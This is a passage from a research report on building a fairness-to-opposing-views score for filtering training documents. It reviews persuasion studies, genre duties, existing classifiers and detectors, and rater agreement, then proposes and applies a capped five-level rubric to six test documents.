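These effects are small. If half of all readers were persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 would mean the message with a rebuttal persuaded roughly 54% of its readers and the one-sided message 46%. A correlation of −0.05 would mean a message that raised objections without answering them persuaded about 47.5%, and the one-sided message 52.5%.

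These effects also vary from one case to the next. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, analysed all 107 studies together and found an average effect of −0.002, because the two kinds of message have opposite effects that cancel out. They estimated that the result of a similar new study could fall anywhere from −0.277 to 0.273, so either format could be more persuasive by a fair margin. The same was true of nearly every choice they examined, including humour, statistics and frightening images. The safest conclusion is that answering objections seldom makes an advocate much less persuasive and sometimes helps.

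A persuasive rebuttal isn't necessarily fair. Stanchi describes research on inoculation, in which people who read a weakened argument along with a refutation later resist the real one. A writer who answers a weak version of the other side's case can produce the same effect. In the homeschooling essay, the parent who invents foolish motives for teachers may well make readers more resistant to what teachers actually say.

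Accurate rebuttals can also mislead if the writer selects only the easy objections. Stanchi advised lawyers to raise the problems they can answer and be cautious about raising the rest. An op-ed writer who does this may deal fairly with three minor objections but omit the serious one, and readers may assume there are no others. Counting rebuttals would reward that writer. A better test is whether the document addresses the objection an informed opponent would raise first.

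The findings also suggest that an unanswered objection can count in a writer's favor. Admitting a problem without solving it makes an argument a little less persuasive, so a writer who cared only about winning wouldn't do it. Suppose the carbon tax op-ed includes the line, "This will hurt rural drivers, and I don't have a good answer to that." The admission gives readers useful information, and it is probably better evidence of good faith than a clever reply would be. "Some people disagree" gives readers no useful information, so it shouldn't earn any credit.

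Advertising works slightly differently. Stanchi reports that admitting a flaw made advertisements more credible even when they didn't answer it, while adding a rebuttal gave no such benefit. Readers may discount a seller's rebuttal because they know the seller wants to make a sale. A sponsored page that admits its product is expensive may therefore be using a sales technique, though the admission is still useful if it is true.

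Researchers disagree about what counts as a rebuttal. One advertisement said readers might not like a toothpaste's colour but would love its fresh taste. Allen classed this as a refutation, but O'Keefe didn't, because the advertisement never answers the complaint about the colour. The same ambiguity will arise when a model annotates documents, so the rubric should give examples of a direct answer, a change of subject and an honest concession.

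Another reason to credit rebuttals on settled claims is that they can help readers resist later attacks. In early inoculation experiments, William McGuire used beliefs that almost nobody questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some participants read only arguments for the belief, while others read an attack on it and a refutation. When everyone then read a new attack, those who had read only supporting arguments were about as easily swayed as those who had read nothing beforehand. Those who had read the refutation were the most resistant.

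A vaccine explainer that describes Wakefield's claim and shows what was wrong with it may protect parents from misinformation better than one that only lists reasons to vaccinate. It could reasonably score a little higher for fairness, though the protection from misinformation can fade within weeks.

### Duties by genre

The table below sets out what each genre allows and requires. Campaign reports have no code of their own, so their duties are partly a matter of judgement. Every genre also forbids false statements, including false accounts of what opponents think.

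| Genre | What it may omit | What it must include | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal brief with an opponent | Decisions that don't bind the court, arguments the opponent missed, most unfavourable facts | Binding authority directly against the client that the lawyer knows of and the opponent hasn't cited | Hiding that authority, or misstating what a decision held |
| Request to a judge who hears only one side | Decisions that don't bind the court | The same authority, plus the facts the judge needs for an informed decision | Withholding an important fact because it hurts the client |
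| Op-ed | Objections and the evidence for them | A clear sign that it is opinion, any financial interest, and the context its own facts need | Presenting a half-truth as evidence, or hiding a payment |
| Press release | Critics' replies and rival proposals | Who issued it and on whose behalf | Hiding the sponsor, or leaving out a fact that reverses the impression given |
| Campaign report | The case for other policies | Who paid for it, its methods, and contrary results on the questions it claims to have studied | Posing as a neutral review while leaving out the main contrary study |
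| Fundraising page | The policy debate and the merits of other charities | Who is asking and what the money will pay for | Exaggerating the need, or misleading donors about how the charity will use their money |
| Sponsored article | The merits of competing products | A prominent label that names the sponsor | Passing as independent journalism |

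## How do existing document scorers treat one-sided text?

A scorer can judge a document by the standards of its genre only if it can identify the genre. The best-documented public scorers sort documents by type and rate qualities such as teaching value, but they don't rate fairness to opposing views. Both the sorting and the ratings affect what happens to one-sided text.

### What does propella-1 do with an op-ed?

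The most detailed of these rubrics belongs to propella-1, a family of small annotator models. Idahl and colleagues wrote about 8,000 words of instructions covering 18 properties and have released more than three billion annotations of documents from major training collections. The rubric has no property for fairness to opposing views or for accuracy, although a page can lose marks for quality if it contains "questionable information".

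The rubric rates the educational value of op-eds as "None/Minimal unless they include actionable how-to guidance designed for learning". This is reasonable for a property that measures teaching, since op-eds rarely include exercises or learning goals. But a developer who filters on educational value alone will discard a careful op-ed about a carbon tax along with shopping pages. Idahl and colleagues similarly note that legal analysis can score low on educational value even when its reasoning is deep.

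Other properties are more favorable to the op-ed. Opinion is one of 18 content types, so a developer can find opinion pieces and apply different rules to them. The quality rating depends partly on whether a document meets basic standards for its intended purpose, so an op-ed can be rated "excellent" without covering the other side. An op-ed can also reach the top level for reasoning if it makes a multi-step argument, though the description of that level includes considering multiple perspectives.

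The property closest to a fairness score is commercial bias, which has five levels from "none" to "pure marketing". Its definition concerns the influence of commercial interests, but two of its four indicators would apply to any advocacy: the document's main purpose ("Inform vs. persuade/sell") and its balance ("Are alternatives/drawbacks mentioned?").

An annotator who follows the definition will find no commercial bias in the carbon tax op-ed or in the campaign page presented as neutral, since nobody is selling anything. An annotator who relies on the indicators could mark down both, because both try to persuade and neither mentions drawbacks. The vaccine explainer could also lose marks if a clinic publishes it with a button for booking an appointment. The button would be a call to action, which is another indicator, and the explainer wouldn't discuss alternatives to the vaccine.

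The small models' prompt omits most of these instructions. Large models annotated the training examples using the full rubric, a prompt of about 14,000 tokens. The small models learned to imitate those annotations from a prompt of about 800 tokens, which only lists the properties with brief descriptions. Someone who read only the short prompt could easily miss the rule about op-eds.

Idahl and colleagues tested the propella-1 models on 3,000 documents. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, scored 0.779 for overall agreement with the reference labels, and the smallest scored 0.729. Each score averages several measures of agreement across 17 of the properties, where 1 is a perfect match. The reference labels came from another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, not from people. If Gemini underrates one-sided writing and propella-1 has learned to do the same, that shared error raises the agreement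 score. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also hadn't yet tested whether filtering with these labels produces better models.

### Where would a list of formats put an op-ed and a brief?

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages by topic and by format, with 24 categories of each. It has formats for legal notices, user reviews and frequently asked questions, but none for opinion. It puts editorials in "Nonfiction Writing", with profiles, obituaries and memoirs, and usually puts an individual's opinions in "Personal Blog", with accounts of personal experience.

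A legal brief doesn't clearly fit any category. "Legal Notices" covers texts such as terms of service, privacy policies and licence agreements, and the instructions exclude research papers about legal issues. In propella-1, the legal document type covers statutes, court opinions and contracts, which are binding or authoritative. A brief is neither binding nor authoritative, but it has the formal language and structure that the rubric describes. The table shows where the six test documents would probably fall.

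| Test document | Content type in propella-1 | Format in WebOrganizer |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine explainer | Instructional | Knowledge Article |
| News report on global warming | News report | News Article |
| Carbon tax op-ed | Opinion | Nonfiction Writing |
| Appeal brief | Legal document, perhaps also opinion | Nonfiction Writing or Legal Notices |
| Campaign page posing as neutral | Reference, or opinion if the annotator notices the advocacy | Knowledge Article, or an organisation's own pages |
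| Scientist's dissenting essay | Opinion and analytical | Nonfiction Writing or Academic Writing |

The campaign page is the most worrying case. WebOrganizer describes a knowledge article as objective and neutral in style and published by a moderated platform or a reputable source. A page that imitates this style well could end up in the same category as the vaccine explainer. Its instructions mention that an organisation's description of itself can look like a knowledge article while promoting the organisation, but they don't cover campaigns on public policy.

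WebOrganizer also assigns exactly one format to each page, whereas propella-1 can assign several types. Labeling a brief as both a legal document and an argument would help a scorer decide which standard of fairness to apply to it.

Wettig and colleagues kept their list short because they wanted categories that people could understand, that covered a reasonable share of the web and that a model could recognise from a page's text and address. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because models couldn't reliably tell them apart. They weren't trying to judge fairness. Other projects now use the same list, including Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025), *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, which adopted all 24 formats for Romanian text, so its labels can't separate opinion either.

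Developers can't rely on software to discover genres unaided, so someone has to define opinion as a category. When Wettig and colleagues had an algorithm group pages by similarity, the groups matched the pages' topics much better than their formats (0.46 compared with 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relationship). Such an algorithm would probably group an op-ed about a carbon tax with other pages about carbon taxes rather than with other op-eds.

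Even with good descriptions, some labels will be wrong. Wettig and colleagues had a large model, Llama 3.1 405B, label about 100,000 pages, then trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels. In a validation set, the large model labelled the format of 79% of pages with at least 75% confidence. On those pages, the format classifier matched the large model's label 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% of the time for the worst format. Briefs and other documents that fit no category well are probably more common among the remaining 21%.

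### Do quality filters remove one-sided genres?

Wettig and colleagues also measured how two popular filters, FineWeb's educational filter and DCLM-fasttext, change the mix of formats. DCLM-fasttext favours pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

| Format | Share before filtering | After the educational filter | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
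| Personal Blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News Article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment Section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Nonfiction Writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge Article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| News from organisations, including press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Legal Notices | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

In these experiments each filter kept about 30 billion of 200 billion tokens, or 15%. So the educational filter kept roughly 63% of the text in knowledge articles, 31% of nonfiction writing, 11% of personal blogs and 5% of legal notices. If the classifier mistook a brief for a legal notice, the brief would be in a category that the filter mostly removes, but the filter scores each page separately and might still keep it.

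DCLM-fasttext cuts press releases to less than a fifth of their original share. Neither it nor the educational filter checks who issued a release or whether it is honest. The educational filter halves the share of comment sections, where a lot of ordinary argument takes place, while DCLM-fasttext increases it by half.

The share of nonfiction writing doubles under the educational filter, but we can't tell from the figures what happens to op-eds. The filter may favour them, or it may favour long historical essays and drop the op-eds. A separate opinion class, like the one Myntti and colleagues used, would help to settle this.

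### Can a detector mistake opinion for propaganda?

Some researchers have built detectors for one-sidedness itself. *Differential Bias* (Palomino, Potthast and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2016 system by Christian Stab and Iryna Gurevych that predicted from a persuasive essay's meaning whether it contained any opposing arguments. Other researchers tried to recognise extremely partisan news by its writing style, and a 2019 competition on that task drew more than 40 entries. Both approaches look only for extreme cases. Detecting that an essay has no counterargument covers only the lowest step of the simple rubric, and it doesn't show whether the genre required one.

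A detector trained on examples can go wrong in a less visible way. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) compared 12,427 articles from five propaganda sites that appeared after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 with 2,371 articles about the war from established newspapers and broadcasters. An automatic classifier sorted both sets into reporting, opinion and satire. It labelled more than 90% of the propaganda as opinion or satire, and the share it labelled as reporting was over six times as high in the mainstream set.

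The satire label probably means little, since human readers in an earlier study rarely called even propaganda articles satirical. But the genre imbalance matters because genre is a confound here. It varies with deception, so a detector could learn to recognise opinion instead.

Suppose that 90 of 100 propaganda articles are opinion pieces, and so are 30 of 100 reliable articles. A detector that can only recognise opinion, and labels all of it propaganda, classifies 90 propaganda articles and 70 reliable ones correctly. Its accuracy is a respectable 80%, but it mislabels all 30 reliable opinion pieces and misses all 10 propaganda articles written as news. Because it gives every opinion piece the same label, it can't distinguish reliable opinion from propaganda.

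In earlier work, a language model had separated the English articles in the two sets with 99.7% accuracy, and a much simpler method based on word frequencies had reached 98.5%. Faye and colleagues worried that such detectors had learned quirks of these collections, so they built a small model and tested it on new sources, on mainstream outlets with different politics from those in training, and on less credible mainstream outlets. One version used only the text, and another also used the article's genre, its topic and counts of 23 persuasion techniques, such as loaded language and exaggeration.

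| Test articles | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy with genre, topic and persuasion | Accuracy of calling everything propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 79.5% | 78.1% | 79.5% |
| New sources | 20.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Mainstream outlets with different politics | 79.5% | 69.9% | 79.5% |
| Less credible mainstream outlets | 20.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |

Faye and colleagues conclude that the added features make detection more robust. The features prevented the worst failures and raised accuracy sharply on new sources, but never above that of a detector that calls every article propaganda. That baseline, shown in the last column, follows from the mix of articles in the tests. The text-only scores are what a model would get by giving every article the same answer, either "propaganda" or "reliable".

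The experiment also always combined genre with topic and persuasion techniques, so it can't show what genre contributes on its own. The researchers treat genre as a useful clue, and it may be one for finding the output of known propaganda sites. But using it that way in a fairness score would penalise writers for choosing to write op-eds. A scorer needs the genre to apply the right standard, but it shouldn't count the genre as evidence against a document. A developer can check for this mistake by testing the scorer on honest and dishonest documents of the same genre.

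### Do people notice when a text is one-sided?

Developers often test an annotator against human judgement, which helps only if people can detect the quality they are judging. Palomino and colleagues tested whether 571 online workers could detect bias in short texts. They built pairs of texts on topics such as tidal energy, with four arguments in each text, and asked which text was more biased or whether the two were equally biased. A text with two arguments on each side counted as balanced, and one with all four on the same side counted as completely one-sided.

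Workers without help got 38% of the comparisons right, hardly better than the third expected from guessing among three answers. Accuracy rose to 64% when workers first had to label each argument as for or against, with a colour for each label. Other workers, who were given an explanation of balance and had to pass a test before starting, reached 74% with the labels and colours and still got 58% right on later comparisons without them. Workers who were good at labelling individual arguments did much better overall, but level of education made no difference.

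Many of the mistakes came from workers judging something other than what they were asked to judge. Some explained their choices by mentioning an emotional tone, and others thought that one text had more facts. People may well call all of these things "biased", so an instruction to "rate the bias" will probably produce a mixture of opinions. Listing the arguments first seems to help people and is worth testing on annotator models too.

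The researchers made artificial texts by putting separate arguments in random order. They measured balance only by the number of arguments on each side, so a text with two arguments that the MMR vaccine causes autism and two that it doesn't would count as perfectly unbiased. The study shows that people find it hard to notice unequal numbers of arguments, but it doesn't test whether they notice unequal evidence.

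### How well do people and models agree on neutrality?

Experts with detailed instructions agree with each other much more. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that scores AI systems' answers to questions about politics and current events. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals helped set the standards. Other specialists then applied them, and the researchers adjusted AI judges until their verdicts were similar to the specialists'.

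The results below are for new test examples. For agreement among experts, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The AI judge's score combines how often its verdicts are right with how many cases it catches, and 1 is perfect.

| What they judged | Agreement among experts | AI judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Neutrality of the answer | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.73 |
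| Whether a claim is true | 0.39 | 0.69 |

An agreement of 0.72 on neutrality is high for such a disputed idea, though the test had only about 160 examples. Surprisingly, the experts agreed far less about whether claims were true. They mostly disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly describe the UN Security Council as having a serious legitimacy problem, and the experts could reasonably differ over how many states that requires.

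This is a warning for a fairness score that depends on what is settled. Judging whether a text is neutral may be easier to standardise than judging its claims. Widely studied claims, such as the one about the MMR vaccine, should be much easier to judge than vague statements about recent politics. The AI judge also tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these cases and found that 60% were real errors or at least ambiguous, so the experts' labels weren't always better.

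Judging by Wilde and colleagues' description, the neutrality standard handles one-sided text sensibly. A judge first sorts the user's prompt into a type, such as factual, normative, loaded or directed, and each type has its own rules. An essay that argues only for a carbon tax is a good answer if the user asked for an essay in favour of one, but a poor answer if the user asked whether a country should adopt one. The judge therefore needs the prompt to assess the answer's neutrality. A web page has no prompt, so a scorer has to use its genre to tell what the writer set out to do.

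The published part of the standard has no explicit rule for settled facts, and the full decision procedure is proprietary. The standard does treat factual and normative questions separately, and the published principles require balance only for normative ones. Answers to loaded questions should correct a false premise "without overcorrection". That suggests an answer to "Why does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" should say that it doesn't, and needn't present a case for each side. In doubtful cases, the fact-checkers called a claim false only if clear evidence contradicted it, and accepted it if there was legitimate disagreement. This rule keeps open claims from being marked false, but it doesn't identify which claims are settled enough for a writer to omit the other side.

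Detailed instructions seem to partly explain the good agreement. Refining the guidelines for classifying sources raised agreement on one set of examples from 0.74 to 0.82. By contrast, Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, gave experienced editors from European public broadcasters deliberately short definitions of four qualities and asked them to rate 30 news articles. The highest and lowest ratings for the same article differed by about two points on average, on a scale that ran to five. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive. The four qualities also didn't include fairness to opposing views; the closest, diversity, rewarded stories about under-reported communities.

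### How fine should the scale be?

NewsBench grades neutrality as pass or fail, whereas the simple rubric for fairness has five levels. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026), a study of chatbots, shows that a scale with few levels can miss differences between answers. It tested whether three small language models would give falsely balanced answers when users expressed doubts about climate change, vaccines or evolution. An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 3 for false balance and for faithfulness to the scientific consensus. The ratings barely changed, however sceptical the user was.

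Finer measures did change. In one model's answers about climate change, the rate of phrases asserting the consensus rose from 0.066 to 0.185 when users were strongly sceptical. Another judge had to pick which of two answers to the same question asserted the consensus more strongly. It chose the answer to the sceptical user in 63.6% of pairs, when chance would give 50%.

The coarse scale missed that the answers became more assertive, because they were already rated near the top for faithfulness to the consensus and had no room to score higher. Its low ratings for false balance were apparently correct, since phrases typical of false balance didn't become more common on the finer measure either.

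Ratings of web documents could cluster in the same way. If most pages get the lowest rating for false balance, a developer can still use a scale from 0 to 3 to find and remove the worst ones. The scale is less useful for ranking the rest in order to show a model the fairest documents more often.

The finer measures have drawbacks too. Counting phrases takes little work, but a page that falsely claims "scientists agree that vaccines cause autism" could score as a firm statement of consensus. Palomino and colleagues recommend comparing documents in pairs because it avoids deciding where fairness ends and bias begins. But comparing every pair among 1,000 documents would take 499,500 judgements, so the method is better suited to testing a scorer on a small sample than to scoring a whole collection.

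## What would a rubric that allows for consensus and genre look like?

The five-step rubric below is an illustration written for this report, and nobody has tested it on real documents. It spells out the allowances for settled claims and one-sided genres in terms an annotator model could follow.

1. Find the document's main claims, up to three, including any that the writer only implies. If the document argues nothing and covers no dispute, as with a recipe, stop and record "not applicable".
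2. Mark each claim as settled, open or unclear, going by the evidence available when the document was written.
3. Identify the genre from what the document does, and look up what that genre must include.
4. Score the document from 0 to 4 on each of four criteria, or mark the criterion "not applicable".
5. Combine the applicable scores, with a cap for misrepresentation.

The annotator has to judge the genre from the document's content, because labels are often missing or wrong. A page that recommends a policy and gives only reasons in favour is advocacy, even if its heading is "Resources". The label matters only for judging whether the document is open about its stance.

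### What does each score mean?

| Score | Accuracy about opposing views | Proportion | Stance disclosure | Material omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Describes opposing views, and the main reasons for them, in terms their supporters would accept | Leaves readers with an accurate idea of how well supported each view is | Makes plain from the start that it argues a position, and names anyone with a stake who is behind it | Leaves out nothing that the genre requires |
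| 3 | Makes small errors that don't affect how strong the views seem | Slightly overstates or understates the support for a view | Makes its position plain from the start, but is vague about who is behind it | Leaves out a required detail that would hardly change a reader's judgement |
| 2 | Weakens an opposing view, for example by leaving out the main reason for it | Gives readers no idea how well supported other views are | Reveals its position late, or in a label that is small, vague or at odds with the rest of the page | Leaves out something required that might change a reader's judgement |
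| 1 | Distorts an opposing view enough to change what it says | Makes a view look much better or worse supported than it is | Claims to be neutral, but lets its position show | Leaves out something required that would probably change a reader's judgement |
| 0 | Invents an opposing view, or replaces opponents' reasons with made-up motives | Treats a settled claim as open or false, or an open question as settled | Claims to be neutral or hides its sponsor, and argues for one side throughout | Leaves out something required that would reverse the impression it gives |

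If a document's main claims deserve different scores on a criterion, the document gets the lowest of them. A document can argue firmly for one answer to an open question without treating the question as settled, but telling readers that no reasonable person disagrees does treat it as settled.

Each criterion needs its own rule for "not applicable":

- Accuracy doesn't apply if the document says nothing about opposing views beyond the fact that they exist. A writer therefore can't earn points by adding "some people disagree".
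- Proportion doesn't apply if the status of every main claim is unclear. It also doesn't apply if the same reader is sure to hear an answer from the other side, as a judge is in a contested case.
- Disclosure doesn't apply to a document that takes no side, or that only asserts settled claims.
- Omission doesn't apply if the annotator knows too little about the subject to say what is missing.

### How should the scores combine?

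The obvious method is to average the applicable scores. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes free rubric-scoring software that does this by default, taking a weighted average and skipping any criterion the model marks as impossible to assess. If no criteria are left, the formula gives a score of 0, so a developer who used it here would have to record "not applicable" separately to keep recipes from scoring 0.

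A worse problem is that averaging can give a respectable score to a report that misleads its readers about the main point. The news report on global warming quotes both sides accurately and leaves out nothing else that a report needs, so it scores 4 on accuracy, 0 on proportion and 4 on omission, for an average of 2.7. Giving some criteria more weight helps only a little. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives essential criteria the largest weights on a scale from −5 to 5, but doubling the weight of proportion would still leave the global warming report at 2.0.

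At the other extreme, a developer could fail any document that fails one essential criterion. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) uses this rule to grade AI models on professional tasks, such as drafting an improvement plan for an employee who is likely to sue. An answer that misses any mandatory point scores zero. The answers that failed this way still met about half of the other criteria, so an average would have given them a good deal of credit for polished work on the wrong problem.

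Requiring a pass on every criterion suits a legal plan that one mistake can ruin, but it's harsh when the annotator makes mistakes. Suppose the annotator judges each of four pass-or-fail criteria correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. A fair document would pass all four only 66% of the time.

A cap is a compromise. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, list it among several repairs for rubrics that models can exploit. One of their examples limits a response to 2 out of 5 if it contains any verifiably false claim. The rubric here uses a sliding cap:

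score = min(average of the applicable scores, 1 + *m*)

Here *m* is the lower of the accuracy and proportion scores, or the only one that applies. A document's final score can't be more than one point above *m*, because accuracy measures whether the document misrepresents its opponents and proportion measures whether it misrepresents the state of the evidence. If neither score applies, there is no cap. The cap lowers the climate report's score from 2.7 to 1.0.

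The cap also applies to the essay by the parent who invents three foolish motives for teachers who oppose homeschooling. The essay scores 0 for accuracy, 2 for proportion and full marks on the other criteria. Its average is 2.5, but the cap reduces its final score to 1.0. The simple rubric could give it a 3.

### The six documents, scored twice

The table shows the scores that each test document would probably get. A dash means that the criterion doesn't apply.

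| Test document | Accuracy | Proportion | Disclosure | Omission | Simple rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine explainer | – | 4 | – | 4 | 1 | 4.0 |
| News report on global warming | 4 | 0 | – | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Carbon tax op-ed | – | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Appeal brief | 4 | – | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Campaign page posing as neutral | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Scientist's dissenting essay | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |

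The vaccine explainer rises from 1 to 4.0 because its claim is settled, so readers get an accurate idea of the evidence without hearing a case for the other side. A longer explainer that also described Wakefield's study and explained its flaws would get the same 4.0, which is the maximum. A developer who wants to favour the longer kind can use the accuracy score, which would be 4 for the longer explainer and "not applicable" for the shorter one.

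The climate report's score drops from 4 to 1.0, and the cap accounts for more than half of the drop. The report would still score 1.0 if it misquoted both people, so a developer has to check the accuracy score to tell the two cases apart.

After the explainer, the op-ed gains the most. Op-eds may ignore objections, so this one loses no points for leaving them out. But it gives readers no idea how many informed people disagree, which holds its proportion score at 2 and its final score at 3.0. One honest paragraph on the best objection could raise the final score to 4.0.

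The brief's score rises from 2 to 4.0 because the lawyer's job didn't include developing the opponent's case, and the annotator can see that she cited the decision most likely to hurt her client. The annotator can't be sure that she didn't hide another damaging decision, so the brief's 4 for omission is less certain than the explainer's.

The campaign page still scores 0, but for the right reasons. Under the simple rubric, adding the line "some researchers disagree" would have raised its score to 1. Under this rubric, the line might raise proportion from 0 to 1, but the final score would be only 0.3 because the page would still omit the main contrary study and be falsely presented as neutral.

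The dissenting essay's score rises slightly. It loses a point on proportion because it mostly argues for a minority view, so some readers will probably think that view is better supported than it is. If the scientist had invented the consensus position instead of stating it accurately, the score would have fallen to 1.0, but the simple rubric would still have given the essay a 3.

These scores depend on judgement, and the cap makes the proportion score especially important. The op-ed's final score would be 2.0 if an annotator gave it a 1 on proportion and 3.7 if they gave it a 3. The small differences among the top four documents therefore mean little.

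### Would yes-or-no questions be more reliable?

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on rubrics for language models and sorts the rubrics by how finely they divide a judgement. Holistic rubrics produce one overall rating, analytic rubrics such as the one above rate several qualities separately, and atomic rubrics consist of narrow yes-or-no questions.

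Overall ratings seem to be a weak choice for political fairness. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compares Wikipedia with an AI-written rival by having several language models rate the bias of their articles. Every model rated Grokipedia as more biased, but agreement between the models' ratings of individual articles was only 0.40, where 1 is perfect. The models differed mostly in strictness, so a threshold on such a rating would keep very different numbers of documents depending on which model the developer used.

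The best evidence for yes-or-no questions comes from health. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) broke graded ratings of AI health advice into many narrow yes-or-no questions. Raters agreed with each other more, and once the researchers removed questions that didn't apply to a given answer, rating took about half as long as with graded scales. The narrow questions were also better at detecting when answers lacked relevant data. A model answered questions for 141 people with conditions such as diabetes, first with their full health data and then without the most relevant measurements. The yes-or-no scores fell consistently, while the graded ratings changed less and sometimes in the wrong direction.

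Their method, like this rubric, depends on deciding which questions apply. A language model made that decision correctly 77% of the time, which was enough to preserve the improvement in agreement. But wrongly skipping proportion can turn a 1.0 into a 4.0, which is a bigger mistake than skipping a question about health advice.

Higher agreement on yes-or-no questions can also be misleading, since two raters who guess will agree more often when there are only two answers. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a model on 100 invented chatbot conversations. Its answers matched the reference labels exactly 87% of the time on the one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% on four graded criteria. On those four, though, it was within one level of the reference 85% to 93% of the time. With a correction for chance and partial credit for near misses, the model scored higher on one graded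 criterion, how natural the writing was, than on factual accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against treating these results as a ranking of question types.

Five levels are sometimes too many. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes an attempt to define five levels for each quality being scored. Even experts couldn't tell neighbouring levels apart on some qualities, so the developers switched those to yes-or-no.

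For qualities that come in degrees, about five levels seems reasonable. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that a five-point scale made ratings modestly more reliable and that seven points didn't consistently improve reliability further. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that people and models agreed best on a scale from 0 to 5. Neither paper involved fairness to opposing views, so these findings are only a rough guide.

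A narrow rubric question can also be the wrong one. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes four yes-or-no flags for bias in chatbot answers. One flag applies if an answer treats one position as the only defensible one, and another if it omits one side's facts or arguments. These flags suit the policy dilemmas in that study, but an annotator who applied them to web pages would give the vaccine explainer both flags.

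The two approaches can work together, with yes-or-no questions deciding the most serious cases. For proportion, the annotator could answer whether informed people reasonably disagree about the claim and whether a reader of the document would think they do. The score is 0 if the answers differ, and otherwise the annotator chooses among the higher levels.

### How can an annotator notice what isn't there?

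Breaking a judgement into small questions can make omissions harder to see. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had language models compare answers with a complete reference answer. Some of the answers were accurate but left out half of the reference's content. When a model checked each claim in these answers, it usually found nothing wrong, because each claim was true. It did far better when it instead looked in the answer for each claim in the reference.

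| Model | Caught incomplete answers by checking the answer's claims | Caught them by checking the reference's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% | 87% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 74.5% |

To score material omission, the annotator should list what the genre requires on the subject before checking the document for it. For a charity's campaign report on lead pipes, the list might include who paid for the report, how the charity tested the water, and any tests that found little lead.

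The list has to be short, because an annotator with a long list of everything a perfect document might include would find omissions everywhere and would again penalise op-eds for leaving out the other side. In a follow-up test with AI-written answers, the models that worked from the reference marked most of the supposedly full answers as incomplete, though nobody had verified that those answers were full.

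Including examples in the instructions should help too, but probably not for every model. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had two older models grade school essays. They added three sample essays and some context to the instructions, and had the models score each quality separately. On one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders about ideas rose from 0.47 to 0.55. Llama's agreement about ideas stayed at 0.55, and its agreement on some other qualities fell slightly.

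Huynh and colleagues also found that complicated rubrics and cautious ways of combining scores tended to lower agreement with people. That counts against the rubric here, which has five steps, four criteria and a cap. A developer should check that it works better than a shorter version.

### One number, separate labels or a ranking?

A single fairness score is easy to use because a developer only has to choose a threshold, but it hides differences that matter. A news article could get the same 3.0 as the op-ed if it described the evidence proportionately but gave a weakened version of one side's case and left out a minor detail. A developer who wants honest advocacy would choose the op-ed, and one who wants a neutral account of a dispute would choose the news article.

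The developer could instead publish the separate labels and let users combine them. Idahl and colleagues designed propella-1's annotations so that users can combine them to select documents with, for example, deep reasoning, little commercial bias and no personal information. Extra labels add little computation because most of the work is reading the document. In one test, a model read about 50,000 tokens a second and wrote about 4,000.

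However, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a separate call to the model for each criterion, so that a good impression on one doesn't influence the others. The model then has to read each document four times, which is practical for a few hundred thousand training examples but takes a lot of compute for a whole collection.

Users can still make the original mistake with separate labels. Someone who kept only documents with an accuracy score of 3 or more would discard the explainer and the op-ed, because neither describes an opposing view. The labels need to come with the claim's status, the genre and a warning that "not applicable" doesn't mean zero.

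A third approach is to rank documents within each genre and keep, say, the best half of the op-eds and the best half of the news reports. This preserves the mix of genres, and the developer never has to decide whether a good brief is fairer than a good explainer. But it keeps bad documents when most of a genre is bad. If 90 of 100 sponsored articles hide their sponsor, the best 50 include at least 40 that do. This approach would also throw out half of the vaccine explainers even if every one of them was excellent.

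It is probably best to store the separate labels, with a short quotation supporting each score, and calculate the single number from them when someone needs it. A developer who later disagrees with the cap can then change the formula without re-annotating anything. Rankings within a genre are more useful for checking the scorer, since they show whether the scorer can distinguish honest op-eds from dishonest ones.

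### Four tests of the scorer

Agreement with human raters isn't enough to validate this rubric, because the raters may make the same mistakes as the annotator. A developer can also change one feature of a document and check whether the score responds as it should.

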